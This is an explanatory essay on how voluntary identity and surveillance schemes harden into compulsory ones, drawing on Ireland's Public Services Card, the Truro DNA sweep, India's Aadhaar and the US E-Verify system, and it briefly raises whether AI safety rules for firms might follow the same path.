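# How voluntary technology schemes become compulsory, and whether AI safety rules follow the same path

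## What it means for a voluntary scheme to become compulsory

Governments and companies often introduce identity and surveillance technologies as voluntary schemes. Some stay optional, some disappear, and others become compulsory, either because a law requires them or because people lose too much by refusing. People disagreed about whether Ireland's Public Services Card, an identity card with a photograph and a chip, had become compulsory. The Irish government introduced it in 2011, at first for people on welfare payments. In 2017 it emerged that the welfare department had withheld the state pension of a woman in her 70s for 18 months because she would not register for the card. The Irish Times' *Woman's pension cut after she refuses to get public services card* reported that the total had reached about €13,000. The minister responsible, Regina Doherty, replied that the card was mandatory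 for anyone using her department's services but not compulsory, since no law obliged anyone to have one. "Nobody will drag you kicking and screaming," she said in Newstalk's *Minister says Public Services Card "mandatory" but not "compulsory"* (2017).

A voluntary pilot is a scheme that its sponsors present as a trial or first phase and that people or firms can refuse without penalty. A mandate is a requirement that someone cannot refuse without losing something they need or have a right to. Hardening is a scheme's change from voluntary to compulsory, either for everyone or for some groups. Doherty's distinction fails under these definitions because the pensioner had a right to the money and lost it by refusing. The card was a mandate for her, even if it was not one for people who claimed nothing from the state. Hardening often happens one group at a time, so a minister can truthfully deny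 that a card is compulsory for the general public while officials are stopping payments to some people who refuse it.

### Three forms of compulsion

A legal mandate is a law or binding order that requires participation and punishes refusal. Irish drivers, for example, must carry a licence while driving, and no other Irish law requires anyone to carry an identity document, according to the Department of Social Protection's *Statement on Public Services Card* (2017). Several European countries go further and require their citizens to have a national identity card.

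Under a conditional mandate, participation is optional in law, but people need it to get a benefit, job, contract or service. An employer imposes one by hiring only applicants who pass a drug test. Applicants can refuse the test, but they won't get the job if they do. Governments also impose conditional mandates. From October 2026 India requires a biometric check against Aadhaar, its national identity number, for refills of subsidised cooking gas, as Burt (2026) reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*.

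Practical compulsion happens without a rule, when the alternative disappears or becomes so slow or risky that few people can choose it. A bank that closes branches, cuts its telephone hours and charges for paper statements has not ordered anyone to use its app, but banking without the app gets harder every year. *The Illusion of Choice* (2026), by the Canadian digital identity industry body DIACC, lists these changes among its warning signs. It argues that choice usually erodes through many small decisions, few of which look like a change of policy. DIACC is an interested party because it exists to promote digital identity, but it also has a reason to warn against coercion, since it argues that people resist systems they see as coercive. Liang's *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* (2026) describes a national digital identity that remains optional while more and more services come to depend on it.

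The difference between the three forms matters most when someone wants to undo one of them. A parliament can repeal a legal mandate, and a court can strike down the rule behind a conditional one. Practical compulsion has no rule to repeal or strike down, so undoing it would mean restoring the alternative, for example by reopening closed branches.

The Irish card shows how a scheme can be voluntary in law and compulsory in effect. Ireland's welfare legislation lets the minister require anyone receiving a benefit to prove their identity, and it disqualifies anyone who fails to do so. The Department of Social Protection had earlier accepted a passport as proof, but it then held that only one procedure would do, a registration that ends with the issue of a Public Services Card. None of these rules orders anyone to hold a card, but a pensioner who declines one loses her pension. On the day of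 Doherty's interview, the department published a page that correctly stated both that the card was "not compulsory or mandatory" for individuals to hold or carry and that people needed it for purposes including child benefit, a first adult passport, citizenship applications and the driving theory test. The department had withheld at least €800,000 from people who did not sign up, according to the Irish Examiner's *Welfare recipients see benefits cut off in row over mandatory cards*.

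Indirect compulsion also let the department avoid settling some legal questions in advance. Registration included a face scan, and by 2021 the department held facial templates, numerical descriptions of faces used for automated matching, for 70% of the population. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, fined the department €550,000 for failing to identify a valid lawful basis for collecting them (*DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology*, 2025). The regulator said so large a collection needed clear and precise rules in law, though it did not object to the registration scheme in principle. A parliament debating an open legal mandate would probably have had to write such rules.

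### Soft surveillance and the Truro case

Compulsion can also come from what other people infer from a refusal. The sociologist Gary Marx treats this as part of a wider move towards "soft surveillance". Hard methods, such as an arrest, a subpoena or a search, rely on open coercion, and the law in principle reserves them for people whom the police have some reason to suspect. With soft methods, the authorities ask everyone to cooperate, suspect or not, and appeal to good citizenship or the needs of the community. Marx's category also includes trading personal data for rewards and convenience, and data collection that people hardly notice.

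He attributes the shift largely to cost. Searching everybody used to be too expensive, the law forbade invasive searches without cause, and people disliked having strangers take fluids from their bodies. A cheek swab is cheap and painless, which weakens the practical and cultural barriers, and consent removes the legal one.

Marx's leading example comes from Truro, on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, where the writer Christa Worthington was stabbed to death in January 2002. Three years later, with the murder still unsolved, the police set out to collect DNA from all 790 of the town's males. Officers approached men at the post office, the pizza place and the grocery store and politely asked for a swab. Any man could say no, but TIME's *The DNA Dragnet* (2005) reported that the officers were taking down the licence plates of the men they approached and meant to note who refused. The police also said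 they might pay special attention to those who did. John Reinstein of the American Civil Liberties Union called this "a particularly insidious form of coercion" in CBS News' *Tiny Town Abuzz About DNA Sweep*.

Many residents felt no pressure. The owner of the local grill gave his sample across the counter, and the police chief said that at least 80% of his e-mail was supportive. Michael Kaelberer, who had lived in Truro for 33 years and disliked the idea, told TIME he gave in because it was "not worth getting on a list if you're not guilty". Once the police keep a record and most men have agreed, a refusal is, or seems to be, some evidence of guilt, and each further man who agrees makes the remaining refusals look worse. Economists have formal models of disclosure in which silence comes to be treated as bad news in much the same way.

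Marx argues that a choice is meaningful only if there are real alternatives and the consequences of refusing are not too severe. When giving information is a condition of entry, work or benefits, he would rather the authorities say so than call it voluntary. He thinks the rules should require it if there is a strong case for collecting it from everyone. He accepts that, other things being equal, asking is better than forcing, because it gives people notice and some room to decline. But he worries that people can recognise and resist an order more easily than a request.

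The sweep did badly as detective work. In April 2005 the police arrested Christopher McCowen, who had collected Worthington's rubbish, based on a DNA sample he had given in March 2004, well before the sweep. The ACLU of Massachusetts said the sample had gone untested for more than a year and argued that mass collections make such backlogs worse. TIME cited a 2004 study by the criminologist Samuel Walker in which only one of 18 publicised American sweeps had succeeded, and that one covered 25 workers at a nursing home. Sweeps in England and Wales did better, with 61 of 292 producing significant matches, about a fifth.

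The terms of consent also proved unreliable. Police had promised to destroy samples that did not match. Keith Amato gave his in early 2002, before the sweep, on the same promise. Six years later he sued because the state still held his records. In *Keith Amato vs. District Attorney for the Cape and Islands District* (2011), a Massachusetts appeal court let his claims for invasion of privacy and breach of contract go ahead, taking his account of the facts as true at that stage. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the settlement required the state police to destroy his electronic DNA profile but let them keep the paper copies.

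### Function creep, lock-in and the two kinds of law

Amato complained about data being kept after its purpose had ended. Function creep is the spread of a system to purposes beyond its original ones. The legal scholar Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more narrowly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". He adds that people use the term to argue that what looks like a series of small extensions amounts to a change in kind.

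In 2020, for example, Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a COVID-19 contact-tracing system, and promised to use the data only to contain the virus. In January 2021 it disclosed that investigators had already used the data in a murder case. A month later it passed a law allowing access to the data in investigations of seven categories of serious crime (Bloomberg, *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes*, 2021).

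The Irish card moved more slowly. Farries (2026) told an Irish parliamentary committee that the system had grown far beyond its original purpose of administering welfare. In 2017 the government had pointed out, as a safeguard, that it was an offence for any public or private body not named in the legislation to ask for the card. In 2026 ministers proposed letting banks and utility companies accept it as identification, though its use would again be voluntary (The Journal, *Government to make Public Services Card a form of identification*). Opposition politicians called the result a "de facto" national identity card (The Irish Times, *Changes to Public Services Card will create 'de facto' national ID card*, 2026).

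Lock-in occurs when earlier adoption makes a system too hard to leave, even if a better one exists. An office that has dismissed the clerks who checked paper documents cannot easily go back to paper, however badly the new system performs.

Standards capture occurs when those who will have to follow a technical standard shape it to suit themselves. It is a risk wherever the firms that know most about a technology also sit on the committees that write its specifications.

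Soft law means non-binding codes, pledges and guidance, such as a company's published promise to test its products. Hard law means rules that courts can enforce or that carry penalties, such as the data protection law the Irish regulator used to impose its fine. The change from soft law to hard law is one form of hardening, and the most common one for firms.

### The cases and the questions

The main evidence on how voluntary schemes become compulsory comes from five identity and surveillance schemes: India's Aadhaar number; E-Verify, an American system that employers use to check whether a worker may legally be employed; face recognition at American airports and borders; the scanning of private messages in the European Union; and identity cards and digital identity in the United Kingdom. The cases include failures and reversals, such as Britain's identity cards, which were scrapped after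 a law had been passed to introduce them. Looking only at schemes that are mandatory today would make the change seem universal. It would also make the causes hard to identify, because a feature the mandates shared, such as early enthusiasm, might be just as common among schemes that stayed voluntary or died. The five cases can show the steps by which schemes become compulsory and what has stopped the process, but they were picked for variety and can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

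In the identity cases, the people bound are mostly individuals facing a state. Some cases fall in between. E-Verify requires employers to check their workers, and an order to scan messages would bind the companies that carry them while exposing the people who write them. The AI cases concern technical standards, safety commitments, pre-release model testing and incident reporting, and the parties bound are firms, many of them very large. Unlike an Irish pensioner, an AI developer has lawyers and lobbyists, helps to draft the rules, and may welcome a mandate that also binds its competitors. Patterns from the identity cases may therefore not hold for AI developers.

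One of the four questions to ask of every case is whom the scheme bound. This is easy to get wrong when a rule names one party but burdens another. For example, DIACC notes that banks, telecommunications companies and other regulated businesses must accept the European Union's planned digital identity wallet by December 2027, while individuals remain free not to use it.

Schemes also differ in what makes them compulsory, which can be a statute, a court ruling, a contract clause or the closure of an alternative. In Ireland, a department changed the scheme's status by deciding how to apply existing legislation, a kind of change that attracts far less attention than a vote.

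Take-up, the share of eligible people who have joined a scheme, is weak evidence of consent once there is a penalty for staying out, though sponsors like to cite it. The Irish department cited the 2.77 million cards issued alongside its claim that most customers accepted the need for registration, but many of those cards went to people who would have lost their payments without one. In Singapore, nearly 80% of the population was using TraceTogether by January 2021, but only after the authorities had announced that places like shopping malls would require it, according to Reuters' *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police* (2021). Even an honest pilot is limited as evidence, because volunteers tend to be the people for whom a system works well, while the errors that matter most under compulsion fall on people who would never have signed up.

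The remaining question is whether a person or firm could still refuse, and what they would lose by refusing. DIACC suggests looking for an alternative of equal quality that is within reach, free of penalties, and advertised well enough that people know it exists. The scheme as a whole can also have an exit through a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The Irish pensioner had neither kind of exit, and refusing the card meant going without her pension.

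## India's Aadhaar number

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian government issues free to residents as proof of identity and address. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the scheme, links each number to ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a photograph. The government launched the scheme in 2009 and described enrolment as voluntary. By the time the Supreme Court gave its final ruling on it in 2018, about 1.2 billion people had a number, and many poor families could not collect subsidised food without one.

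### How enrolment and authentication work

To enrol, a person goes to a centre with documents showing their name, address and date of birth. An operator records these details and takes their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. UIDAI then compares the new biometrics with all those it already holds and issues a number if it finds no match. This search should stop one person from getting two numbers, so officials saw Aadhaar as a way to get rid of "ghosts", the invented or duplicate names on welfare lists that let corrupt officials collect money. Having a number does not entitle anyone to welfare or prove citizenship.

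Authentication is a simpler comparison. In a ration shop, for example, the customer shows a ration card already linked to an Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a reader. The reader sends the print to UIDAI, whose computers compare it with the one stored under that number and return a yes or no. An iris scan, a face scan or a one-time code sent to a registered phone can replace the fingerprint.

A family can lose a benefit if it has no Aadhaar number, or if a clerk mistyped the number or never linked it to the ration card. The same can happen if the fingerprint reader has no signal or fails to match a print. Old age and manual labour wear down fingerprints, so matches fail more often for elderly people and labourers, who depend on welfare more than most.

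### The launch and the first court orders

UIDAI issued the first numbers in 2010 without a statute. A parliamentary committee rejected the government's bill in 2011, and enrolment continued under executive authority. Without a law, the government had no clear power to compel anyone to enrol. But officials wanted to use the number to clean up welfare lists, and it was of little use for that if claimants could leave it off the form. In 2013 the petroleum ministry began paying the cooking gas subsidy into Aadhaar-linked bank accounts in some districts. Customers there had a few months to link their number before they had to pay full price. Some states also began asking for the number when families claimed rations.

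K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, challenged the scheme in the Supreme Court. On 23 September 2013 the court ruled in an interim order that "no person should suffer for not getting the Aadhaar card", even where an authority had issued a circular requiring it. In 2014 the court told all authorities to change any forms that made the number compulsory, according to The Caravan's *Ten Things For Which Aadhaar Was Made Mandatory* (2017). The government suspended the gas subsidy scheme in early 2014, and the version it launched later that year let customers without Aadhaar receive the subsidy in an ordinary bank account.

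In August 2015 the court limited the use of Aadhaar to food rations and cooking gas. Two months later a larger bench also allowed it for the national rural employment scheme, pensions, the employees' provident fund and a basic bank account programme, on condition that it stayed "purely voluntary" until the court decided the case. The Hindu later reported that Chief Justice H. L. Dattu asked the Attorney General, Mukul Rohatgi, to promise that the government would not insist on Aadhaar until the ruling "or a legislation is introduced in the Parliament". Rohatgi promised that nobody would lose a benefit for lack of a card.

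This compromise protected people who refused, on paper. It also let departments build the number into the payment systems of some of India's largest welfare programmes. Dattu's wording pointed to the event that might release the government from its promise.

### The 2016 Act and the requirements that followed

Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act five months later, in March 2016. The government, which lacked a majority in the upper house, had introduced it as a money bill, which that house cannot block. The Act entitles every resident to a number without requiring anyone to have one. But section 7 gives central and state governments a general power to impose conditional mandates, by requiring the number, or authentication, from anyone claiming a subsidy, benefit or service that the central government's main fund pays for. Claimants without a number must apply for one, and the authorities must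 accept another form of identification in the meantime.

In September 2016 UIDAI told ministries and states that any notification they issued should make authentication or proof of an Aadhaar number compulsory. They could accept other documents only "till such time Aadhaar number is assigned".

The government argued that the Act had superseded the interim orders. The petitioners replied that the orders stood until the court decided the case, and the court seemed to agree when it suspended an Aadhaar requirement for university scholarships in the same week as the UIDAI circular. Central and state governments still imposed new requirements. The Caravan listed ten introduced since October 2015, including those for school exams in Maharashtra, the national engineering entrance test, airport staff passes and the cooking gas subsidy. The list also included the rural employment scheme and the Employees'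 Pension Scheme, although the court had told the government to keep Aadhaar voluntary for rural employment and all pensions. Rural workers had until 31 March 2017 to enrol, and nearly 78,000 active workers had no Aadhaar number at the end of 2016.

One of the ten was an announced pilot, in which Indian Railways planned to make Aadhaar checks optional for older passengers' discounted tickets from January to March 2017 and compulsory from April. An optional phase like this gives people a few months to comply with a requirement its sponsor has already decided to impose.

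The court had warned in 2015 that it might treat compulsion as contempt, but it did not use that power to stop the new requirements. In January 2017 a bench that included the new Chief Justice, J. S. Khehar, declined to bring forward the main hearing, which had been pending since October 2015. Later that year a bench led by Khehar repeated that Aadhaar was voluntary for subsidies, but saw no objection to the government requiring it for bank accounts and tax returns. By November 2017 the petitioners counted about 252 schemes that required it. Departments had little reason to wait for a judgment, and as more payments moved onto the number each month, it became harder for the judges to order a return to the old system.

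### The 2018 judgment

On 26 September 2018 a five-judge bench upheld the Act by four votes to one. The majority accepted section 7 because it considered the loss of privacy small compared with the aim of getting welfare to the right people. It kept the requirement to link Aadhaar to tax records but struck down the rules that made people link it to bank accounts and mobile phones, along with the part of section 57 that let private companies demand authentication under a contract. Schools and exam boards could no longer insist on Aadhaar, and no child could lose a benefit for lack of it. The majority also read "benefits" narrowly, so that section 7 did not cover pensions that government employees had earned. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, held the whole Act unconstitutional, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill.

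The outcome nearly reversed the distinction that Khehar's bench had drawn a year earlier. Welfare claimants, whom the interim orders had protected, could now lawfully be required to use Aadhaar, while customers of banks and phone companies could refuse. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again, with the customer's consent.

### Biometric payments in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence in favour of biometric welfare comes from a similar system that predated Aadhaar's use in welfare. The state of Andhra Pradesh issued smartcards that stored fingerprints and a photograph, and used them to pay social security pensions and wages from the rural employment scheme. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) persuaded the state to choose by lottery which subdistricts would get the system first. The trial covered eight districts with about 19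 million people. The economists compared 112 subdistricts that started early with 45 that started more than two years later, and surveyed thousands of households in both groups. The results for the early subdistricts include people without cards, so they don't depend on who chose to enrol.

The main outcome was "leakage", the gap between what the government pays out and what people receive. In the employment scheme it fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41% of its level in the comparison group. Households' earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same. Workers also spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and got their money six to ten days sooner. In the pension programme, leakage fell by 2.8 percentage points. The economists found no sign that poorer or more vulnerable people were worse off, and estimated that the reduction in leakage from the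 employment scheme was worth $38.5 million a year, over nine times the cost of the system.

The state kept paying people who had no card. It required only 40% of a village's beneficiaries to enrol before moving the village to the new system. Everyone else collected cash from the same local agent, who checked their papers and recorded the payment by hand. After two years, only about half of all payments used smartcards. In the converted villages, people without cards were paid as quickly as people with them, which suggests that payments sped up because they were made in the village, not because of fingerprints. Leakage fell only among households with cards, though this comparison is weaker than the main one because workers who were more active were more likely to enrol.

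In Andhra Pradesh leakage fell by 41% even though the manual route stayed open and carried about half the payments. The economists had considered that the manual route might ruin the reform. If genuine workers enrol and the remaining names are mostly fake, corrupt officials can keep stealing through that route, and leakage will hardly fall until the state closes it. This is the best anti-fraud argument for compulsion. Closing the route might have reduced fraud further, but the trial did not estimate by how much, or how many genuine people would have lost their wages.

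Two other findings limit how widely the results apply. About 90% of enrolled workers preferred the new system, but 60% feared that the reader would not work when they went to collect their money. The economists also wrote in VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other states and had put a great deal of political effort into the project.

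### Biometric rations in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, began introducing a stricter system in 2016. Its ration shops used Aadhaar to authenticate a member of each family before handing over subsidised grain. The same three economists studied the change in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025). A lottery again set the order of introduction, this time across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries.

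Authentication alone did not reduce leakage, probably partly because shopkeepers in Jharkhand often cheated by giving real customers less grain than their quota, which fingerprint checks don't detect. Authentication also made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average family, and families that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

In mid-2017 the state began using the electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and cut new deliveries to match. Shopkeepers who had sold grain illegally had less than their records showed, and they passed part of the shortfall on to customers. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount that legitimate families received. The lottery did not determine the timing of this step, so the evidence for its effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect of authentication.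 Across all the reforms, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to ghost beneficiaries. According to The Wire, economists found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. Governments often cite the number of deleted names as a measure of fraud prevented, but in Jharkhand that would have been wrong for most of the cards.

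Andhra Pradesh kept a manual route for anyone without a card, and the later mandates mostly narrowed it. Section 7 still promises another form of identification, but the UIDAI circular offered this only to people waiting for a number, not to those who had a number and could not get a match. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the central government returned to the problem in October 2026 with rules under which people without Aadhaar would keep their benefits. The need for such rules ten years after the Act suggests that people could not rely on the legal promise when they claimed benefits.

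### The dispute over deaths

In September 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Her mother said the girl had starved after officials cancelled the family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. State officials blamed malaria. Right-to-food activists later compiled lists of dozens of deaths from hunger across India and attributed many of them to problems with Aadhaar.

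It is hard to know how many of these deaths Aadhaar caused. Poor families rarely have medical records that would show hunger, and malnutrition makes infections more dangerous, so a family that blames hunger and a health official who blames illness can both be partly right. Both trials surveyed too few households to detect an effect on deaths. The Jharkhand study found that the state had struck large numbers of genuine families off the ration rolls, which supports one step in the activists' account, but it cannot show what happened to those families afterwards.

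Anecdotes can also make a scheme look worse than it is. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials whose illicit income was shrinking passed on far more bad stories about smartcards than good ones, and the state nearly scrapped the project in 2013. It kept the system partly because of the trial's results.

### The arguments for and against compulsion

The government mainly argues that welfare money belongs to taxpayers and that officials and middlemen were stealing it. Rohatgi told the Supreme Court that Aadhaar was a reliable way to identify the real beneficiaries. Harish Salve, appearing for the state of Gujarat, argued that it let people deal with welfare schemes without intermediaries. He said anyone who wanted to live in a forest without contact with the government was free to do so, but the government was a trustee of public money. Some independent evidence supports direct payment. Barnwal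 (2015), cited by Muralidharan and colleagues, found that paying the gas subsidy through bank accounts and biometric checks reduced payments to ghost customers.

Critics reply that the government has overstated the savings. India's national auditor examined the gas subsidy in 2016 and found that lower oil prices explained about 92% of the fall in its cost. The Jharkhand deletions also cast doubt on the claimed savings, since cutting off a genuine family reduces spending too.

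Critics point out that even a low rate of authentication failure can exclude many people in India. About 800 million people are entitled to subsidised grain, so a 1% failure rate would affect 8 million of them. The government replies that authentication rarely fails outright, that the law provides alternatives, and that the old system also excluded people. The last point deserves weight because, before smartcards, officials in Andhra Pradesh often reported work under the names of real people who had received neither work nor wages. Those people lost benefits too, and biometric checks made this kind of fraud harder.

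Critics also object to the collection of biometrics itself. The petitioners argued that using a single number across many services would let the state track a person's life, and that people who would go hungry if they refused could not meaningfully consent. Rohatgi denied that the scheme was a tool of state surveillance. The 2018 majority relied on limits on what UIDAI may record, and reduced how long it may keep authentication records to six months. These limits address the concern about tracking better than the concern about consent.

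Biometric payments can reduce theft when a capable state introduces them, and the Andhra Pradesh results are too large to dismiss. But people without a card could still use the system there, so those results are weak support for removing other ways to collect benefits. The Jharkhand trial came closest to testing that change, and genuine beneficiaries bore much of the harm.

### Aadhaar in late 2026

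Since 1 October 2026, the petroleum ministry has required a biometric check for subsidised cooking gas, which it said would remove duplicate connections and stop businesses from using household cylinders. IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026) reported that oil companies had been asking customers to authenticate since October 2023, and that some 274 million, almost 90% of the total, had done so by 19 September 2026. Around 30 million had not. Customers who had already authenticated did not have to do so again, and others could do it when a cylinder was delivered, so the rule is far less burdensome than a fingerprint check at every visit to a ration shop.

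People who refuse to authenticate with Aadhaar can still buy gas at the market price, but they must register their choice with the oil company, and they get 5-kg or 10-kg cylinders, subject to local availability. The subsidy was worth about 210 rupees on a standard 14.2-kg cylinder in September 2026. The trade journalist Burt wrote that the rule effectively makes the number mandatory, which is true for households that cannot afford the market price. The ministry's announcement, as IANS described it, offered the market price to customers who "do not wish" to authenticate and made no separate arrangement for those who try and fail. The 2014 version of the subsidy let people without Aadhaar receive the money. The new rule ends that option, though the great majority of customers had complied before the deadline.

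In August, the government of Delhi told its departments to link the Aadhaar number of every welfare beneficiary, and departments that keep those numbers in a shared store cannot delete them, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi to roll out Aadhaar Data Vault system* (2026). In October, the government made proof of Aadhaar compulsory for electricity subsidies (Hindustan Times' *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries* (2026)). In November, it did the same for electric vehicle subsidies (Amar Ujala's *वाहन नीति* (2026)).

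Yet on 14 November the press reported a Delhi notification that allowed authentication "on voluntary basis only" for a new platform holding details of all the city's welfare beneficiaries. Officials must ask for consent, tell people that they can use a passport, voter card, driving licence or other official photo identification, and serve those who refuse or cannot authenticate, according to Business Standard's *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (2026). The difference is probably that Section 7 lets governments attach conditions to subsidies, while the platform relies on separate rules for "good governance" that permit only voluntary authentication. The platform's safeguards match what the Supreme Court asked for in its interim orders, but they may matter little to someone who must give the number anyway to get cheaper electricity.

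Two days later the Supreme Court dealt with people who want to authenticate and can't. Amar Jain, an advocate, had told the court that many blind and low-vision people still could not complete Aadhaar's face scan without help, despite earlier directions from the court. Having to depend on someone else took away their privacy as well as their independence. The judges warned the central government and UIDAI that they would face contempt proceedings unless they provided a detailed response and a fixed timetable for an accessible method (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*). The court noted that authentication was essential for welfare, pensions, rations and banking, although in 2018 it had struck down the rule that made people link Aadhaar to their bank accounts.

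## The E-Verify employment check in the United States

India applied its Aadhaar requirements mostly to people claiming welfare, while the United States made employers responsible for checking workers. E-Verify, a free online system, compares a new worker's details with government records of who may legally work. Congress created it in 1996 as a four-year voluntary pilot. Thirty years later, Congress has neither made it permanent nor required all employers to use it, but federal contractors and some or all employers in 21 states must do so.

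### How a check works

Since 1986, American law has forbidden employers to knowingly hire unauthorised workers. Employers must also inspect each new worker's documents and complete a form called the I-9. An employer who uses E-Verify enters details from that form on a website, including the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship or immigration status. The system compares them with Social Security Administration records and, if necessary, Department of Homeland Security records. In the 2017 fiscal year it confirmed 98.9% of cases instantly or within a day, according to *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification*, a 2018 briefing by the Congressional Research Service.

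If the records don't match, the system issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". The employer must tell the worker, who has eight federal working days to contact the relevant agency and contest the finding. A worker who does nothing, or contests it and loses, receives a final nonconfirmation, and the employer must promptly dismiss them. Employers may not penalise a worker who is contesting a finding, or use E-Verify to screen applicants before offering them a job.

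E-Verify can check whether a new worker's details belong to someone who is allowed to work, but it is much worse at checking whether the worker is that person. Someone who borrows a cousin's papers can pass. For passports, green cards and one type of work permit, the employer can compare the photograph on the document with the one on file. But workers choose which documents to show, and only about 5% of cases in 2016 and 2017 used the photograph check.

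Where E-Verify is voluntary, only the employer has a choice. New workers face the same check whether their firm chose to join or was required to, and they cannot refuse it and keep the job.

### From pilot to nationwide programme

The I-9 form did little to stop illegal hiring, because workers could easily get convincing forged documents. In 1994 the bipartisan Commission on Immigration Reform made an electronic check its first recommendation, according to the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation. The commission expected the check to strengthen enforcement and reduce discrimination against people who looked or sounded foreign, since employers would no longer have to judge documents by eye.

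The 1996 immigration act set up three pilots. The Basic Pilot, the only one that survives, began in November 1997 in California, Florida, Illinois, New York and Texas, the states with the largest unauthorised immigrant populations. Nebraska joined in 1999. In 2003 Congress extended the pilot to November 2008 and ordered its expansion to all 50 states by 1 December 2004. The government renamed it E-Verify in August 2007.

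Few employers volunteered to use E-Verify. Official timelines disagree about the early numbers, but even the higher count, in *E Verify History and milestones* (2018), shows only 3,478 employers in 2004. Enrolment grew faster after the check moved fully online in 2005, and faster still after governments began to attach conditions. E-Verify's *History and Milestones* gives 24,560 employers in 2007, 88,244 in 2008 and 157,303 in 2009. By April 2018 the total had reached 779,722, about 13% of American employers. Enrolled employers made 34.9 million checks in the 2017 fiscal year, compared with about 65 million hires outside farming, so large employers are probably overrepresented among them.

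### Conditions on contractors and other employers

The 1996 act barred the federal government from requiring private employers to join, except those that had broken the rules on employing immigrants. It oddly said that each federal department "shall elect to participate in a pilot program". In 2007 the White House budget office told all federal agencies to start checking new hires that October.

The Bush administration then made the check a condition of things that private employers wanted. From April 2008, foreign graduates in science and engineering could work for an extra 17 months after their studies, but only for an employer enrolled in E-Verify. Another rule let some farm workers start with a new employer before the government had approved the paperwork, if that employer was enrolled. The largest group affected was federal contractors. President Bush ordered agencies to make the check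 a condition of their contracts, and the rule took effect on 8 September 2009 after several delays. Covered contractors must check all new hires and existing employees who work directly on the contract.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, sued over the contractor rule, arguing that it broke the ban in the 1996 act. A federal judge in Maryland rejected that argument in 2009, reasoning that nobody has to become a government contractor. The minister responsible for Ireland's Public Services Card made much the same argument as the judge in 2017. It is more persuasive for contractors than for pensioners, although a firm that sells mostly to the government might also have little choice.

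Enforcement seems to have lagged behind the rule. In November 2026 the government notified 1,579 contractors, holding more than $53 billion in contracts, that they might not be complying (Newsroom America, *DHS and GSA Flag $53 Billion in Federal Contracts Potentially Noncompliant with E-Verify*, 2026). They could lose their contracts or the right to bid for new ones. Edward Forst, who heads the government's main purchasing agency, called doing business with the federal government "a privilege". Contractors have until 16 December to reply (Betz and Mizell, *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*, 2026).

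### Arizona's law and the Supreme Court

In July 2007 Arizona's governor, Janet Napolitano, signed the Legal Arizona Workers Act, which required every employer to use E-Verify from 1 January 2008. A court could suspend the business licence of an employer who knowingly hired an unauthorised worker, and revoke it after a second offence. The act set no penalty for failing to use E-Verify, but employers who used it gained a legal presumption, which prosecutors could rebut, that they had not knowingly broken the law. This was a weak safe harbour, a rule that protects from liability those who follow a named standard.

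Business groups and civil rights organisations challenged the act, arguing that federal law overrode it and that Congress had meant E-Verify to be voluntary. On 26 May 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the act by five votes to three in Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on an exception in the 1986 law that lets states punish employers through licensing laws. He read the 1996 ban as a limit on the Secretary of Homeland Security alone. The federal government had argued in the contractor case that Arizona could impose the requirement because "the State of Arizona is not the Secretary of Homeland Security".

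Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that Congress had good reasons to keep the programme voluntary while it was still experimental and making errors. On the majority's reading, however, Congress had stopped only one official from making the pilot compulsory and had said nothing about state legislatures, which left them free to require it.

The governors of Alabama, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee signed laws covering private employers in June 2011. Florida first applied the check mainly to public employers and their contractors, then extended it in 2023 to private employers with 25 or more workers. E-Verify's latest published list, from September 2024, includes 21 states that make enrolment a condition of contracts or business licences. Several of these states cover only public bodies or their contractors, so the total overstates how far compulsion has spread.

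Other states resisted. Illinois tried to stop employers from enrolling until the databases became more accurate, but a federal court struck down its law in 2009. In 2011, California barred its cities and counties from requiring private employers to use the system. Whether an employer must use E-Verify therefore depends heavily on where it hires.

### The Westat evaluations

The government commissioned independent evaluations from the research company Westat, which worked on the early ones with Temple University's Institute for Survey Research. The evaluators surveyed employers, interviewed workers, reviewed employers' records and analysed the system's data.

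The original measure of E-Verify's errors was the share of workers it eventually confirmed who had first received a mismatch. It fell from 4.8% in the pilot's first two years to 0.3% in the spring of 2010. But this measure misses authorised workers who never contested a mismatch, perhaps because their employer never told them about it. It also counts unauthorised workers who passed with someone else's papers as correctly confirmed.

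In a 2009 report, Westat estimated that from April to June 2008, E-Verify's initial check wrongly failed to confirm about 0.8% of authorised workers and wrongly confirmed about 54% of unauthorised workers. The error rate for all workers was 4.1%. The 54% estimate is less certain than the 0.8% because nobody has a reliable record of who is working illegally.

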